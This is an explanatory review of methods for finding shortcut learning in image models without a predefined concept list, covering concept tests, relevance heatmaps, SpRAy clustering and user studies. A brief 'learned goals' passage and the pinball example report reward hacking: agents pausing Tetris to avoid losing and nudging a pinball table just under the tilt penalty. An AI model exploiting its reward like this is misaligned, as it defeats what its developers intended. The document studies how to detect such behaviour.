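# Finding Unanticipated Shortcuts and Learned Goals in AI Models Without a List of Concepts

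## What is an unanticipated shortcut, and why can a list of concepts miss it?

A shortcut is a cue that leads a machine-learning model to right answers without having a valid connection to the task. It is unanticipated if nobody thought to check for it. Developers train the model on examples, such as chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "healthy", and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which part of the image the model should use, so the model can learn any cue that correlates with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia is more common at some hospitals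 than others, so recognising the hospital let the model guess reasonably well.

Ordinary testing does not catch this kind of shortcut because developers usually test on a random part of their data, which contains the same accidental patterns as the rest. In a toy problem that Geirhos and colleagues built, a small network had to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the ordinary test, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures from the same source could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

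The problem is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its foot. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was reacting to tiny head movements its questioners made without knowing it.

### Terms

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. A *confound* is the property of the data that makes the shortcut work, such as a photographer's tag that appears mostly on pictures of horses. The two can come apart, because a dataset may contain a confound that a particular model never uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces confounds to two origins. Some are in the world: waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so a bird classifier can get by on the background. Others come from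 the way people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a signature. (Statisticians use *confounder* more strictly, for a common cause of two things that therefore occur together.)

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the list of numbers that a layer produces is called an *activation*. An *attribution* is a score for how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to the output. A *heatmap* is a picture of the attribution scores of an image's pixels. For the pneumonia detector, the heatmap would ideally highlight the metal token.

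Many papers use *feature* for any property of an input. In research on the inside of language models, it often has the narrower meaning of one entry in a large dictionary that a program learns in order to rebuild activations from a few entries. Such a feature is identified only by a number until a person or another model labels it, usually based on the inputs that activate it most. A *concept*, by contrast, is something people already have words for, such as stripes or sarcasm.

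### How a concept test works

The obvious way to look for a shortcut is to guess what it might be and test for it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method for this, based on *concept activation vectors*.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one experiment, thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, and a linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the striped points from the others. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the arrow perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped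 side.

Now take a photo *x* of a zebra, with activation *a*, and let *h*(*a*) be the network's score for "zebra". The analyst asks how fast this score rises if she nudges the activation a tiny distance ε along *v*:

S(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how much the zebra score would change with each number in the activation, and the dot product gives the rate of change along the stripes direction. A positive S means that a little more stripedness would raise the zebra score. The concept's score for the whole class is the share of zebra photos with a positive S, so 90 photos out of 100 gives 0.9. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

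To test whether the scores meant anything, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell to find out what each network used. The networks relied mostly on the picture itself for cabs, but sometimes relied on the caption for cucumbers. The concept scores followed this pattern closely.

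That is decent evidence that the test works when the right concept is on the list, though it still needs care. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that a common way of fitting the vectors can produce arbitrary scores, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that a vector for one concept can be entangled with another.

### What happens to a concept that nobody supplied

Kim and colleagues knew to test for captions because they had put the captions there. An analyst without that knowledge may not test for the cue the network relies on. In a layer with a thousand neurons, the gradient has a thousand components. Each concept test measures the gradient along one direction, so twenty concepts yield twenty numbers. If the network relies on a cue whose direction is at right angles to all twenty, none of the numbers reflects that reliance. The result may be worse if the cue's direction overlaps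 with one of them, because some of the reliance then shows up in that concept's score and the analyst attributes it to the wrong concept.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with X-rays of hands, from which a model should estimate bone maturity. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto all the pre-puberty images, and a model trained on these images came to rely on the tag. When they included the tag among the concepts, the test detected this reliance. When they looked only at the other concepts, they could not statistically distinguish the tag-reliant model's scores from those of a normal model. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but it is the result we would expect from the algebra. The test missed another shortcut, a blurred background, even when they included it among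 the concepts, so naming a shortcut is necessary but not always enough to detect it.

A longer list of concepts should catch a good number of shortcuts, but it could still miss some. A language model can write out thousands of candidate concepts in minutes, and "hospital tag" would surely be among them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an "unknown" concept need not be exotic. It is one that the researcher could not have picked out in advance as the answer, even if she knows the concept well. But somebody still has to find clean examples of every concept on the list, which is difficult for some cues. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks use fine patterns in images that are almost invisible to the human eye, and it is hard to see how anyone would think to list these.

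The people who first examined Hans also had a list. In September 1904, a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo watched the horse closely and ruled out "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar", but the head movements were not among these.

### Propose, interpret, confirm

The alternative is to use a method that produces concepts as outputs. Peng and colleagues distinguish such tasks from those where concepts are inputs. To find a shortcut this way, the method must propose a candidate, someone must interpret it, and someone must then confirm that the model's output depends on it.

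Machines are good at proposing possible shortcuts. A program can sort thousands of heatmaps into groups, or list the internal features that best predict an output, without being given any concepts. The resulting images or numbers must then be interpreted to produce a claim in words. For example, if the heatmaps for a group of wolf photographs highlight the background, the model might be relying on snow, brightness or winter forests. Language models can now help with interpretation. Given texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that do not, they can suggest what the first set has in common, though the suggestion may be wrong or too broad.

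Confirming a suspected shortcut requires a *counterfactual test*, which means changing only the suspected cause and checking whether the output changes. A correlation is not enough, because a confound correlates with the label whether or not the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test by adding the suspected signal to inputs that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the suspected class, then counting how often the answer flipped to that class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time.

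The difficult part of that definition is the word "only." When Pfungst put large blinders on Hans, the horse got 6% of its answers right in trials where it could not see the questioner and 89% right in trials where it could. Hans wore the same blinders in both, so being upset by them would not explain the difference. Pfungst also found that he could get the horse to respond at will by making the head movements on purpose.

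A negative result can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names from their résumés did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Someone who tested the tool only by removing names might have concluded that gender played no part.

Whether a confirmed cue is a *shortcut* depends on the task, so examining the model alone can't settle the question. In the bird example, the background is an illegitimate cue if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes, if the task were instead to classify birds by where they live, the background would be the right cue and the birds' features would be the distraction.

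In real cases, judging whether a cue is a shortcut takes expertise. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades eye disease in diabetics and found that it gave weight to a type of aneurysm when assigning the mild grade. This would have reassured a layperson, since the aneurysm is a genuine medical sign, but it concerned the doctor they consulted because the sign belongs to a more severe grade. The model did often grade mild cases too high. Some automatic methods try to do without the expert by assuming, for instance, that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended solution. That is often true of shortcuts in general, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular cue is legitimate.

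### How unanticipated was it?

Papers on this subject often report that a method "discovered" something, but they use the word for quite different achievements. Asking who knew what before the method ran helps distinguish them.

The most impressive case is one where the researchers themselves didn't know about the cue. It is also the hardest to establish, because researchers seldom write down their expectations beforehand, and a cue that seems surprising in a paper may be one they already suspected. When a test by Kim and colleagues linked the concept "female" to the class "apron", they openly wrote that such results confirmed a suspicion. Even a genuine surprise doesn't show how many other cues the method missed, since nobody has a list of those.

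Much more often the researchers knew the cue and hid it from whoever used the test, as with the hospital tag on the hand X-rays. Planting a cue provides a known right answer, so researchers can count hits and false alarms. But a planted cue is always something a researcher was able to think of, and it is usually strong. The models that Adebayo and colleagues counted as spurious followed the planted signal at least 85% of the time, and an accidental shortcut may well influence a model less.

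In other cases, people knew the symptom but not its cause. The pneumonia detector did badly at new hospitals, which gave the researchers a reason to look for a problem and an idea of where to look. Pfungst was in the same position halfway through his work. Hans tapped out the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew it and 8% of the time when nobody did, so Pfungst knew the horse was getting something from the questioner, but not what it was. Finding the cause in such cases is useful, and may be what helps a practitioner most, but it is weaker evidence that the method would have found the problem in a model that seemed to work fine.

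### Learned goals

A *learned goal*, or learned objective, is harder to find with the same methods. It is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across different situations, whether or not its developers intended it. One place to look for such goals is in systems that act step by step and receive a numerical reward for the result. Geirhos and colleagues cite an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead learned to pause the game to avoid losing. This is an instance of *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a loophole in the reward. Anyone who watched the game could see the pausing, but an unintended goal could also stay hidden until the model encounters a situation its developers never set up. An analyst can photograph stripes or crop out a hospital tag, but it is much less clear which pictures or texts would count as examples of a goal, or what to remove from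 an input to take the goal away. Several different goals can also fit the same behaviour.

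## How does clustering heatmaps reveal a shortcut?

An analyst might see from the heatmap of a single horse photograph that the classifier relied on something in the corner. She can't tell whether this happened once or in a fifth of all horse photographs, and looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically. If a classifier reaches the answer "horse" in two different ways, its heatmaps for horse photographs should fall into two groups. The analyst then has only a few groups to inspect.

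### From an answer to a heatmap

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP starts from the network's output, such as a score of 6 for "horse", and passes that amount backwards through the layers to the pixels. The amount a neuron receives is its *relevance*. LRP divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one contributed.

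Let *z*ᵢⱼ be the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the layer above. In the simplest version, this is the activation of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection. The relevance of neuron *i* is then

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Suppose neuron *j* has a relevance of 6 and two neurons feed into it, with contributions of 2 and 1. The first receives two thirds of the relevance, which is 4, and the second receives the remaining 2. If a neuron feeds into several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each.

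The fractions for each neuron *j* sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. This is the *conservation property*. When the process reaches the pixels, their scores sum to the output:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

Because of this, an analyst can add up the scores in any region of the picture. If the scores of a tag's pixels sum to 3 and the output is 6, LRP attributes half of the output to the tag. Erasing the tag wouldn't necessarily lower the output by 3, because the network isn't linear and the remaining pixels could produce a very different output.

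The simple rule is also unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out, because the denominator becomes tiny and the shares enormous. Some versions of LRP therefore add a small constant to the denominator, which loses a little relevance, while others handle positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions for different models and layers, so a heatmap depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the model.

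LRP also differs from the gradient that concept tests use, because it divides up the output instead of measuring the response to a tiny change. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods on networks trained to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. After roughly 40 rounds of training, the networks began to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce above it. The LRP heatmaps showed growing relevance on the tunnel as this strategy developed, but the gradient maps showed none.

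### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy begins with a heatmap for every image in a class. It shrinks them to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to tiny shifts. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance within each cell of a 20-by-20 grid, and got much the same results with grids from 5-by-5 to 50-by-50.

The program then builds a *similarity graph*, in which each heatmap is a point and each link has a weight that says how similar two heatmaps are. In the 2019 study, a link had weight 1 if either heatmap was among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. These weights go into a matrix *S*. A second matrix, *D*, has the sum of each row of *S* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Together they give the *graph Laplacian*:

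*L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. To see what *L* does, imagine attaching a number to every heatmap. Multiplying by *D*⁻¹*S* replaces each number with the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, so multiplying by *L* gives the difference between each number and that average. An *eigenvector* of *L* is a set of numbers for which this difference is the same multiple of the number at every heatmap, and the multiple is the *eigenvalue*. If the eigenvalue is small, similar heatmaps have similar numbers. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a symmetric version of this matrix, which has the same eigenvalues.)

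Six heatmaps might form two groups of three, with a similarity of 1 between heatmaps in the same group and 0.1 between heatmaps in different groups. Each row of *S*, excluding the heatmap's similarity to itself, would then sum to 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.3.

- If all six heatmaps get the number 1, each number equals the average of its neighbours. The difference is 0, so the first eigenvalue is 0. Every similarity graph has this eigenvalue, so it carries no information about groups.
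- If the first group gets 1 and the second gets −1, a heatmap in the first group has a neighbour average of (2 − 0.3) / 2.3 = 0.74. The difference is 0.26, which is the second eigenvalue.
- The other four eigenvectors set members of the same group against each other. For example, the first group could get 1, −1 and 0 while the second gets only zeros. The first heatmap then has a neighbour average of −1 / 2.3 = −0.43, and the difference is 1.43.

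The six eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0.26, 1.43, 1.43, 1.43 and 1.43. The jump after the second is the *eigengap*, and it suggests two groups, hence two strategies. The second eigenvector also shows which heatmap belongs to which group, since its numbers are positive for one group and negative for the other. With more groups, an ordinary clustering algorithm can sort the heatmaps by their numbers in the first few eigenvectors.

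Real heatmaps are seldom this tidy. If the similarity between the two groups were 0, the second eigenvalue would also be 0, and the analyst could count the zeros. If the similarity were above one third, the largest jump would come after the first eigenvalue, and she would conclude that the classifier had only one strategy. Other clustering methods might also work, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for choosing this one.

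Finally, an analyst looks at the photographs and heatmaps in each group and works out what they have in common. Clustering helps most here when a cue affects only some of the images. If every horse photograph had a tag in the same corner and the classifier always relied on it, clustering would produce one large group and no informative eigengap, though the analyst might still notice the bright corner in that group's heatmaps. Clustering could also miss a cue that appears in different parts of different pictures, because the program treats heatmaps as similar when their relevance falls in the same places.

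### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs long used to compare image classifiers. Its 2007 version has 9,963 images and twenty classes. They examined a neural network and a *Fisher vector* classifier, an older design that computes statistics from small patches of the image. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a score for ranking the horse photographs above the rest) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Comparing these scores would not have revealed that the models worked differently.

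For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other things that appear at riding competitions. The remaining two highlighted a source tag, a line of text at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. One of these groups contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, probably because resizing all heatmaps to the same shape moves the tag to a different place depending on the photograph's shape.

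When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, they got only one main group, and the neural network's heatmaps for those photographs also formed one group. Both models could have used the tag, which was a confound in the data, but only the Fisher vector classifier used it as a shortcut.

Counterfactual tests gave quite convincing evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, this classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

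But several of the same researchers had already found the tag before clustering was used, by looking at individual heatmaps, and had reported it in 2016. They had also already found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them. These cases show that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut, and they give some idea of how many images the shortcut affects. They are weaker evidence that SpRAy can find a new one.

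The aeroplane class provides that evidence. Here the problem was in the neural network. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at its border. For a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this usually added plain blue bands at the top and bottom. The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all twenty classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with these bands. When they ran SpRAy, the eigenvalues for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps, and one small group of heatmaps had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges.

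To check this, they replaced the repeated pixels by mirroring the picture's edge, cropping the picture to a square, or filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it the most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or random colours did.

Adding a suitable plain border to about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes raised their aeroplane scores, and bands at the top and bottom had a larger effect than bands at the sides. We would expect this if the network had learned to treat a strip of empty sky as a sign of an aeroplane. The result for noise is weaker evidence, since a strange border might disrupt the network whatever the picture shows.

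The researchers say they did not know about this cue, had missed it when checking by hand, and found it through clustering. The cue was fairly weak, since the network recognised aeroplanes mostly by the aeroplanes themselves and the border only helped. That makes the find more impressive in a way, because a weak cue is easier to overlook than a tag that decides the answer.

In the same class, clustering missed that the Fisher vector classifier also relied on plain background, mostly in the upper left of the picture. This hardly showed in the eigenvalues, so an analyst who read only the eigengaps could easily have missed it too. The researchers noticed it when they looked closely at a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps made with t-SNE, a separate visualisation method.

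The 2019 study is also well known for a network that learned to play Video Pinball on the Atari. The network scored better than people, but its heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. Watching the game showed that it steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. It moved the ball through a pipe on the right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved the ball to the left, where it could score repeatedly by sending the ball through another pipe.

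The researchers worked this out from individual heatmaps and the matching moments of play. When they later applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of the game, they found three main groups, one from the phase on the right and two from the phase on the left, with the ball high or low. Clustering therefore recovered phases they had already identified. It also could not have shown what the network was achieving in each phase. A heatmap can show that the network relies on a pipe and not on the flippers, but someone has to watch the game to see that the result is nearly endless scoring.

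### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues for twenty classes by eye, but this is much harder for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) extends SpRAy to identify which classes the analyst should look at first.

Their version computes a *separability score*, τ, for each class. It describes every heatmap by its numbers in the main eigenvectors, divides the heatmaps into clusters and compares two quantities: how far apart the clusters are, and how spread out the heatmaps are within each cluster. The technique for this is Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that separate the clusters best. The right number of clusters is unknown, so the program repeats the calculation for several clusterings and averages the results:

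τ = (1 / |𝕂|) Σ *R*(*C*)

Here 𝕂 is the set of clusterings, *C* is one of them and *R*(*C*) is its separability. In the example with six heatmaps, the second eigenvector puts one group at 1 and the other at −1, with no spread within either, so the groups are as separable as they can be. A high τ means the heatmaps of a class form distinct groups, and at least one of these groups might reflect a shortcut.

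Anders and colleagues applied this to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and found a strange collection of candidates:

- The "laptop" class had the highest score. One large group contained almost the same computer-generated picture over and over, a laptop seen from behind with different designs on its lid.
- For "garbage truck", one group of heatmaps highlighted a watermark in the corner.
- For "carton", there were two watermarks, one with Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right.
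- For "stole", a kind of shawl, the relevance in one group was on the heads of the mannequins wearing it.
- For "mountain bike", it was on a grey border around the photograph.
- For "swimming trunks", it was on men's bare upper bodies.

Someone listing concepts to test for "stole" would probably not have included mannequin heads. But the cues found in the heatmaps were only candidates, and the researchers' later experiments suggest that some had little influence. For several of the cues, they pasted the cue onto every photograph in a test set and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy collapsed with a jigsaw cutting pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class, though such a pattern is arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. The Chinese characters also clearly reduced accuracy. The garbage-truck watermark barely changed it, even though the watermark had stood out in the heatmaps.

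Accuracy could miss some of the watermark's effect, because the watermark might raise the "garbage truck" score too little to change the answer. Even so, a neat cluster and a bright heatmap did not reliably indicate that a cue would change the network's answers.

The ranking can also miss shortcuts. To test it, Anders and colleagues judged by eye whether there was a likely shortcut in each of the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top classes, a higher score was a good indicator of a likely shortcut. Among the others, the score was little better than guessing, and even a few of the lowest-scoring classes contained likely shortcuts, so a low score does not rule one out.

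A high score can also come from groups that show no shortcut. For "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most to the score contained good photographs of swimming trunks. The group with the upper bodies came third out of 32, so an analyst who checked only the top group in each class would have missed it.

This group also stood out best when the researchers clustered relevance at one of the network's middle layers instead of on pixels, where the laptop lid and the grey border stood out best. That makes sense, because a border is always in the same place, whereas a person's upper body can appear anywhere in the picture and the network has to recognise it first.

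We can estimate how often SpRAy misses a shortcut only when we already know whether the network learned one. Anders and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured a fifth of its images and trained a separate network. They then coloured all the test images to see whether the network would mistake other digits for the one coloured in training. For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the networks often made this mistake and the separability scores were high, as they should be. The network for 8 also tended to call coloured digits "8", but its score was close to zero, so SpRAy missed the shortcut. The network for 1 had a high score but made comparatively few mistakes. Colour is a very simple cue, so one clear miss in ten networks is not very reassuring.

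### Brain scans

SpRAy is well suited to medical images, since even a specialist may not know which details a network relies on. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls of similar age and sex. They kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data, so a network could not do well in the test by recognising someone from the training data.

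The researchers suspected *skull-stripping*, a step in preparing the scans that removes everything outside the brain and leaves a sharp artificial edge where the brain meets the empty background. They made eight versions of the data, using scans with and without the skull, each in its original shades of grey and in black and white at three different brightness thresholds. Turning a scan black and white removes the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves mostly shapes. They trained a model 30 times on each version, using ten ways of dividing the data and three random starting points.

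| Version of the scans | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| With skull, shades of grey | 71.12% |
| Without skull, shades of grey | 81.63% |
| Without skull, black and white (highest threshold) | 81.56% |

Removing the skull from the scans improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, and then removing nearly all the detail inside the brain made almost no difference. In the average heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance was along the brain's outline. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a shortcut from the skull stripping.

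This is plausible, but these results don't prove it. Accuracy on black-and-white scans shows that a network can do well without the finer detail, but a network with access to that detail may still have used it. Also, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's size and shape are partly legitimate cues.

A test on scans from the researchers' own region is more informative. Accuracy for greyscale stripped scans fell from 81.63% to 72.90%, while accuracy for scans with the skull stayed about the same, at 72.31%, so nearly all the benefit of stripping disappeared. Two of the three black-and-white stripped versions did even worse, at 58% and 52%. The researchers found that stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in the local scans relative to the original ones, which would mislead a network that relied on volume. However, the local patients and controls came from two separate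 studies, so other differences between the groups may also have contributed.

SpRAy had only a small role. The researchers already suspected skull-stripping, and their case rests mainly on comparing the eight versions and their average heatmaps. But for a network trained on black-and-white scans that still included the skull, the clustering unexpectedly revealed a group of heatmaps in which part of the relevance for "Alzheimer's" was on the skull itself. That could be a real shortcut or an accident of how LRP spreads relevance. Training another network on scans without skulls cannot settle the question, because the new network may learn something else. Settling it would require altering the skull in the scans, leaving the brain unchanged, and checking whether the original network's output changes.

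## Do explanations help people who do not know what to look for?

The researchers who applied SpRAy to photographs and brain scans knew how to read heatmaps, and they often had a suspicion before they began. Someone who receives a finished model may have neither advantage. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and has no reason to suspect that it relies on a hospital tag. In the 2022 study cited earlier on concept activation vectors, they tested whether three common kinds of explanation would help her, and their findings are the main early negative result on the subject.

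### Three planted signals

The researchers planted a signal in one class of the training images. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, which is much harder to notice than the other two. They did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

They then used the counterfactual test described earlier to check that the models had learned the signals. Its result is the model's *spurious score*, where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for an image *x* and *c* is the signal's class:

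score = P( *f*(*x* + signal) = *c* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *c* )

A "spurious" model had to score above 0.85 for just one signal, while a "normal" model had to stay below 0.1 for all three signals in every class.

The study covered four kinds of heatmap based on gradients, concept activation vectors, and *influence functions*, which rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's error on a given picture. Three measures compared the resulting explanations:

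- The *known-signal measure* applies to images that contain the signal. It compares the spurious model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so a high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the two models' explanations of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' explanations of images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the explanation would then point to the signal even when the model ignores it.

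The researchers evaluated heatmaps with a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal measure was 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. Heatmaps could point to a visible signal in an image that contained it, but they mostly missed the blur. The false-alarm measure for the tag was 0.51 to 0.68, so a normal model's heatmaps also tended to highlight a tag that the model did not use. The heatmap method that was best at highlighting the tag also had the worst false-alarm value.

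The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps did not reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps on ordinary images was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. The conclusion may still be right in practice, because the engineer has only one model and would have to notice that its heatmaps look odd without a normal model's heatmaps to compare them with.

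Influence functions could even make a defective model look better than a normal one. For a sensible model, the training images that matter most for a given image should usually belong to the same class. But the proportion that did was higher for models that relied on a planted signal than for normal models.

The researchers also tested ACE, a method that needs no list of concepts. It cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts, so a concept can't become a candidate unless it first becomes a segment. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

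### Two hundred participants

Similarity scores might not reflect what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. They judged models that classify dog breeds, with the help of heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or no explanation at all. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median ratings:

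| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious model. With one, only concept scores did, and only for visible signals.

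The explanations had some effect on people who had received no warning. Their median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 without one. For influential images, this means little because the normal model also got a 3. With heatmaps or concept scores, the spurious model's median was one point below the normal model's, which could be a faint sign that participants noticed something. But a one-point difference is weak evidence on this scale, because participants who got a warning and no explanation rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one.

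### Does the result apply to clustering?

The study's results do not directly apply to SpRAy. The study's cause-for-concern measure uses images without the shortcut signal, and its participants looked at explanations one at a time, whereas SpRAy clusters the heatmaps of a whole dataset, which may include images with the signal. Anders and colleagues argue that an accidental cue, by its nature, remains in some training images, so analysing the data together with the model's use of it can expose the cue. The study also did not test layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmap method that SpRAy normally uses.

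Clustering could also give analysts a specific cue to look for, which the warned participants already had. If a group of heatmaps seems to highlight a hospital tag, an analyst can collect images with and without the tag and run a concept test. Anders and colleagues use concept activation vectors this way, to check candidate cues found through clustering.

However, a user may realistically have no affected images. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a user who downloads a model that someone else trained. The model recognises horses partly by a copyright tag, but the user's own small dataset contains no tags. The heatmaps for these images highlight the horses, so the user reasonably concludes that the model is sound. The model may later mistake a photo of a cat with a copyright tag for a horse. SpRAy can't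 help here, since no heatmap of the user's images could show the tag.

Linhardt and colleagues therefore try to weaken unknown shortcuts without finding them. In the simplest version of their method, they multiply each neuron's activation *a* by

*c* = E[*a*²] / (E[*a*²] + λ)

Here E[*a*²] is the neuron's average squared activation on the user's data, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If λ is 1, a neuron that responds to horses and has an average of 9 keeps 90% of its activation, while a neuron that responds to tags and has an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. (A refined version does this to combinations of neurons, because one neuron may respond to both horses and tags.) In the paper's experiments with images and text, the correction strongly reduced the models' reliance on hidden shortcuts. But the user still doesn't learn what the shortcut was, and the formula would weaken a legitimate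 cue just as much if it were missing from the user's data.

### A classifier in place of the user

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) criticizes Adebayo and colleagues' measures as hard to interpret. In one demonstration, fake heatmaps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. The measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show which kind works best.

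Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell, from a single explanation, whether it came from a spurious model or a clean one. An ideal classifier's average error in bits would equal 1 minus the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of explanations, which is 0 when the sets have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

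Researchers planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60.

Heatmaps gave accuracies of 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes. Influential training images gave 0.80 to 0.89 on dSprites but 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. A method that extracts concepts from a model's activations did worst in most cases, with accuracies of 0.57 to 0.74 across both datasets.

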